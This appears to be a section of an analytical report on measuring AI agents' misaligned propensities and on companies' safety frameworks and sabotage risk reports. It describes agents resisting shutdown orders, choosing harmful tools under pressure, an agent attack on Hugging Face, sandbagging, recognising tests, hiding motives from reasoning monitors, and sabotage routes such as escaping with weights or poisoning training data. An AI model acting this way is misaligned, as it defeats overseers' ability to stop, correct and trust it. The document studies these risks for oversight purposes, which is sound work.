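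Their objection to mental language is less convincing. Deception is hard even to define without referring to what the deceiver believes. The comparison with an actor also fails once an agent has real tools, because an agent that plays a thief while holding a real password can still steal something. A company cares how the role it deploys behaves, whether or not anything lies behind the role.

The evidence has also improved since 2025. Shutdown experiments now compare different wordings, and signed orders with unsigned ones. In the attack on Hugging Face, nobody had scripted the temptation, which answers the complaint that misbehaviour appears only in staged stories. However, the investigators classified the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning, and Summerfield and colleagues warn that such reasoning may only partly reflect the process that produces a model's actions.

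### Whether tests with the same label agree

If two tests measure the same propensity, the models that do badly on one should do badly on the other. Even small changes within a single test can disrupt that agreement. Each of the 979 scenarios in *PropensityBench* gives an agent a job and two tools that could each finish it, so the choice between them doesn't depend on skill. One tool is safe, and the other comes with an explicit warning about the harm it would cause. The safe tool then keeps returning errors, while messages put the agent under one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources.

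Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79.0% of cases. OpenAI's o4-mini chose it in 15.8% of cases, but this rose to 59.3% when the tool had a harmless name. In one scenario, the researchers renamed a tool for forcing access to restricted logs so that it sounded like an ordinary setting, but kept its function and the warning about its consequences the same.

Either figure could appear in a report as the model's propensity to use harmful tools. The higher one is probably closer to real use in one respect, because programmers seldom name a function after the damage it can do. But real tools don't usually come with a clear warning either. Because the safe tool never works, the agent can only do harm or fail. The benchmark is therefore a good match for the step in overreach where an agent meets an obstacle, but it is a poor guide to how agents behave when their permitted methods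 work.

Li and colleagues' comparison of twelve models on four safety benchmarks is the broadest check on whether benchmarks agree. Its Kendall's W of 0.10 is below the 0.25 that four random rankings would average, and corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of rankings. The p-value of 0.94 means random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time.

This is strong evidence that "safety" is not a single quality, but weaker evidence that tests of the same property disagree, because the benchmarks covered different kinds of risk.

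The shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues allow a closer comparison because they gave the same orders to the same seven models in three kinds of work. The models' ranking by failure rate was fairly stable across the three (Kendall's W of about 0.85), even though Qwen 3.8 27B failed 13 times as often on one benchmark as on another. A developer could use such a test to choose the more obedient of two models, but not to predict how often either will ignore an order in a new setting.

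But all three sets of tests came from one team, and agreement between different teams' methods would be more convincing. In Palisade's experiment, Grok 4 resisted shutdown in most runs even after being asked to allow it. The later Grok 4.6 failed to obey at most 0.4% of signed orders in any of the three kinds of work that Biyani and colleagues tested, though it failed to obey 7.3% of unsigned orders on Terminal-Bench 2. Better training could explain the difference, but so could the methods, since Palisade gave the agent a shutdown script to sabotage and Biyani and colleagues recorded the agent's next reply. Running the same models through both tests would show which explanation is right.

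### What zero failures can show

Suppose testers run an agent 300 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean series is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of runs.

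| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But the test can't distinguish a very safe agent from a moderately risky one, because an agent that fails once in a thousand runs would still have a 74% chance of passing all 300.

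The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. The UK AI Security Institute found no sandbagging in 2,700 transcripts. If the transcripts are independent and the monitor catches every case, the upper limit on the sandbagging rate is 0.11%. If the monitor catches only one case in four, the limit rises to about 0.44%.

Evaluation awareness weakens a clean record much more. If the agent recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well whenever it does, only about 30 of the 300 runs show how it acts when it believes the task is real. Thirty clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. If the agent recognises every test, clean runs put no limit on how often it fails outside tests.

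## From test results to decisions

Even a valid test changes nothing unless somebody has decided what to do about its result. A town that decides to close its flood gates whenever the river reaches four metres has chosen a gauge, a level and a response, so nobody has to argue about them while the water is rising. AI companies have made similar if-then commitments. learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an unofficial summary, gives the example that once a model's knowledge of biology could help people make weapons, the company has to put matching safeguards in place. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

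Tests of agents measure proxies. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold, but it doesn't treat a high score as proof.

A framework therefore needs a rule for unclear cases. Suppose that, of ten models tested, six are clearly below a threshold, one is clearly above it, and three are in doubt. A rule that applies only to models shown to have crossed the threshold would cover one model, while a rule that applies whenever the company can't rule this out would cover four. OpenAI writes that it has used the stricter rule out of caution. It first announced that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, then ran more tests. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person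 guiding each step. Astra became its first model at the Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards.

### Four frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that links capabilities to safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to write such a policy. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

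| Framework | Capability or risk it names | What decides | What follows | Shutdown resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Autonomous sabotage, and automated research | The company's overall judgement | A published risk report | Not in the definition of either threat model |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Mainly cyberattack skill, combined with long-range autonomy | Tests, then judgement | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment | Only in a companion document's definition of loss of control |
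| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Reasoning that could undermine human control, and automated research | Early-warning tests, then a review | Safeguards and a safety case | Mentioned as a concern |
| EU code of practice | Loss of control | The developer's own risk tiers and criteria | No release while the risk is unacceptable | In the definition of loss of control |

Anthropic's two threat models appear in *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The misalignment threat model covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act autonomously and deceptively to a moderate degree. Reliance and access depend on the organisation using the model, so testing the model alone cannot show whether this threat model applies. Anthropic decided that it applied to Mythos Preview and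 rated the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August it raised its misalignment rating to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the company's later report.

AI systems cross the threshold in the automated research threat model if they could either replace a whole set of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every automated research task, but those tasks had become too easy to distinguish between strong models. Only one of 18 employees Anthropic surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The survey is some evidence that the model couldn't replace a set of researchers, but little evidence about whether it could accelerate progress that much.

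On the pace of progress, Anthropic found that capabilities had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, a range mostly above a doubling. It still placed the model below the threshold because it traced the gains to particular advances by human researchers and confirmed this by interviewing them. The decision therefore depended on who had caused the acceleration, which no test of an agent can measure.

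The exact wording of the threshold also mattered. Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's change log that readers could have taken an earlier version to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. A revision on 2 April ruled out that looser reading. The company had observed a roughly fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview, so the model would have crossed the threshold under the looser reading.

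Anthropic may have crossed the threshold since then. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report, relays a claim by CASRAI, an organisation for research administration. According to CASRAI, the wording in Anthropic's stock market filing had changed by 10 November from the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research to it "has met" the threshold. The claim is second-hand, but Techkoll also cites the Financial Times's report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

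OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, links autonomy to misalignment through cyberattacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay, welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company but objects that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cyber risk. Safety experts said OpenAI had failed to add the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that a high cyber rating required them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which this one had not demonstrated. It would have been easier to see who was right if long-range autonomy had been defined in advance by a task length and a success rate. Months later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked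 independently for days. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then began rewriting the framework.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets levels for research automation and for what it calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches the lower level of instrumental reasoning when it is stealthy and understands its situation well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out the model undermining human control. One proposed safeguard is automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning. DeepMind's approach resembles Anthropic's misalignment threat model, but puts more weight on what the model can do than on how much access it has.

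The EU code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It leaves developers to set their own risk tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with the code, has three for loss of control:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks less well than experts, and deceive people only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting |
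| 2 | Match an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade several methods of detection |
| 3 | Surpass the best experts on most complex projects, work alone for long periods and evade control so well that monitoring can't rule it out |

OpenAI's examples for the top tier include acquiring resources "against active countermeasures", which a test with active defenders would measure. Shutdown appears in OpenAI's definition of loss of control but not in the tiers. The tiers rank models by capability, regardless of whether they obey orders to stop, so a weak agent that ignored every such order could remain in the lowest tier. This ranking makes sense as a warning system, since a weak agent can do less damage. But a company also needs to know how often its agents ignore orders to stop, which the tiers don't measure. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for risks related to AI self-improvement.

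### An inability argument in use

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), who wrote it, describe it as practice for future duties, since Opus 4 had not reached the relevant threshold. Much of their case is an inability argument, which runs in five steps:

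1. **List the ways the harm could happen.** The report considers nine, including poisoning the training data of future models, escaping with its own weights, and keeping a rogue deployment running inside the company.
2. **Identify what they require.** Many of them require an agent to carry out a long plan reliably without anyone noticing.
3. **Test for those abilities.** Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. In SHADE-Arena, a test that gives an agent an ordinary task and a harmful one to hide, it could not stop mentioning the harmful task when it reasoned in writing.
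4. **Check that the failure is genuine.** Anthropic argued that hiding an ability would be hard for a model under heavy training to perform reliably, and that Opus 4 fitted a gradual trend from earlier models.
5. **Limit the conclusion.** The argument covers Opus 4 and similar models. Anthropic extended it to Opus 4.1 but not to the newer Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

The second step leaves a gap, because some sabotage takes only one action. Anthropic was least able to rule out that the model would leak the company's secrets to harm it, although such a leak is far removed from a catastrophe. The third step was weak too, because Anthropic had little confidence that it had drawn out the model's best performance on the sabotage tests.

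Anthropic therefore added three other arguments: it found no sign of dangerous goals that persisted across conversations, it had experience with similar models, and it had some monitoring and security. It warned that the risk could rise substantially if any one of these weakened.

The inability argument was the first to weaken. Claude Opus 4.5, released a month after the pilot report, had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, so one could still have called it unreliable on tasks longer than tens of minutes. Whether the argument still held depended on how reliable a saboteur needs to be, and the report had not specified a success rate.

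### What METR accepted and disputed

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low and accepted the conclusion for each of the nine pathways. It also accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, but it had three significant disagreements with the rest of the argument.

Anthropic had assumed that a model with a hidden motive would have to reason about it in writing, where monitors could see it. METR thought a model could learn to hide the motive without writing about it, much as a person can keep a secret without planning each sentence. This would be more likely if training had penalised the model for revealing such thoughts. Anthropic first told METR that any such penalty had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the penalty may not have been negligible,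 and revised the report.

METR also thought that Opus 4 might recognise a test without writing that it had. If so, its good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests was weaker evidence about its goals than the company claimed.

The remaining disagreement was about two pathways: sabotage of safety research and poisoned training data. Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of either. METR wrote that current systems could conceivably manage such sabotage if there were no precautions.

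None of these objections changed METR's conclusion, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. They would matter more for a more capable model. METR also had limited means of checking what Anthropic told it. It interviewed only one employee to compare with the company's written answers, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training.

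METR raised smaller points about the inability argument. Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR considered such scaffolds impractical and thought that level of skill was still far too low for sabotage. It also disputed Anthropic's claim that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, arguing that the model might be waiting for a better opportunity.

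### After inability

By February 2026, ruling out that a model had crossed the research threshold had become harder and more subjective than Anthropic wanted. It had promised to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 first discusses experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, then turns to tests of the model's alignment. The argument about what the model is unable to do comes last and is now much narrower. Anthropic mainly argues that the model couldn't undermine the tests of its alignment, rather than that it couldn't carry out sabotage.

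The ability to deceive therefore matters most. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examined whether Mythos Preview could reason without revealing its thoughts, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) starts from the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment.

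Multiplying the chances that propensity and safeguards arguments each fail probably makes them look stronger together than they are, because a model that has fooled the tests is probably also better than average at fooling monitors. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has harmful goals that the tests missed, and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail. If the failures are independent, the combined chance is 0.5%. But if the safeguards fail 60% of the time against a model that has fooled the tests, the combined chance is 3%, six times as high.

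Anthropic's August claims reflect this difference. The company considers safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from unknown misalignment that pervades the model's behaviour.

A company can test safeguards by attacking them. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape its sandboxes and reach the internet. The company now writes safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. During training, when it knows least about a model's alignment, it relies most on containment and monitoring. A successful escape therefore reveals a weakness in the containment as well as the agents' cyber skill.

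Incidents also provide evidence for assessing these arguments, but mostly against safety. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack that it could not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, and test its monitors on incidents people had already identified, to make a record without incidents more convincing.

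### Thresholds or judgement

Critics of Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy want the company to bind itself in advance. Version 3, which replaced the earlier policy in February 2026, relies on published safety goals and risk reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by thezvi, relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects that a separate compliance framework places no binding limits on the company's internal use of its models, where a rogue deployment would start.

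Commercial pressure is the strongest reason to fix thresholds early. Anthropic had to decide whether AI or its own staff had caused an acceleration in progress, and one answer would have triggered additional duties. Even an honest company may find the convenient answer more persuasive when a valuable model is ready for release. If the threshold was set a year earlier, outsiders can see that the company has changed its standard and can object.

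Those who favour broader judgement reply that a company can't foresee which tests will still be useful. Anthropic's record supports this. In 2024 it had to replace its placeholder tests of autonomy. It also found that it couldn't confidently predict how much a model would improve with a sixfold increase in scale, which its safety margin required it to do. By 2026, its research tasks no longer distinguished between strong models. OpenAI combines test scores with a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

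Competition is the other argument for flexibility. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending a more flexible approach, points out that strict commitments may hold back responsible companies while irresponsible ones race ahead. Early commitments could therefore include an escape clause for when a rival without such limits is close to building more capable models. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the change doesn't increase overall risk.

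An escape clause like this protects a careful company from losing its influence, but it also makes the commitment weakest when competition is fiercest. If each of three companies may relax its safeguards once a rival does, one company's decision to relax frees the other two to do the same. Limits that apply to every developer would avoid this. According to the essay, voluntary policies were partly meant to lead to such limits by giving regulators a minimum standard to build on.

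Fixed test scores have become outdated too quickly to decide such questions alone, but companies can commit in advance to who will review the evidence and what will happen if the reviewer disagrees. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers. METR asked Anthropic to predict its models' performance beforehand and to specify which evidence would change its conclusion if it came out differently, which would make the company's judgement easier to check.
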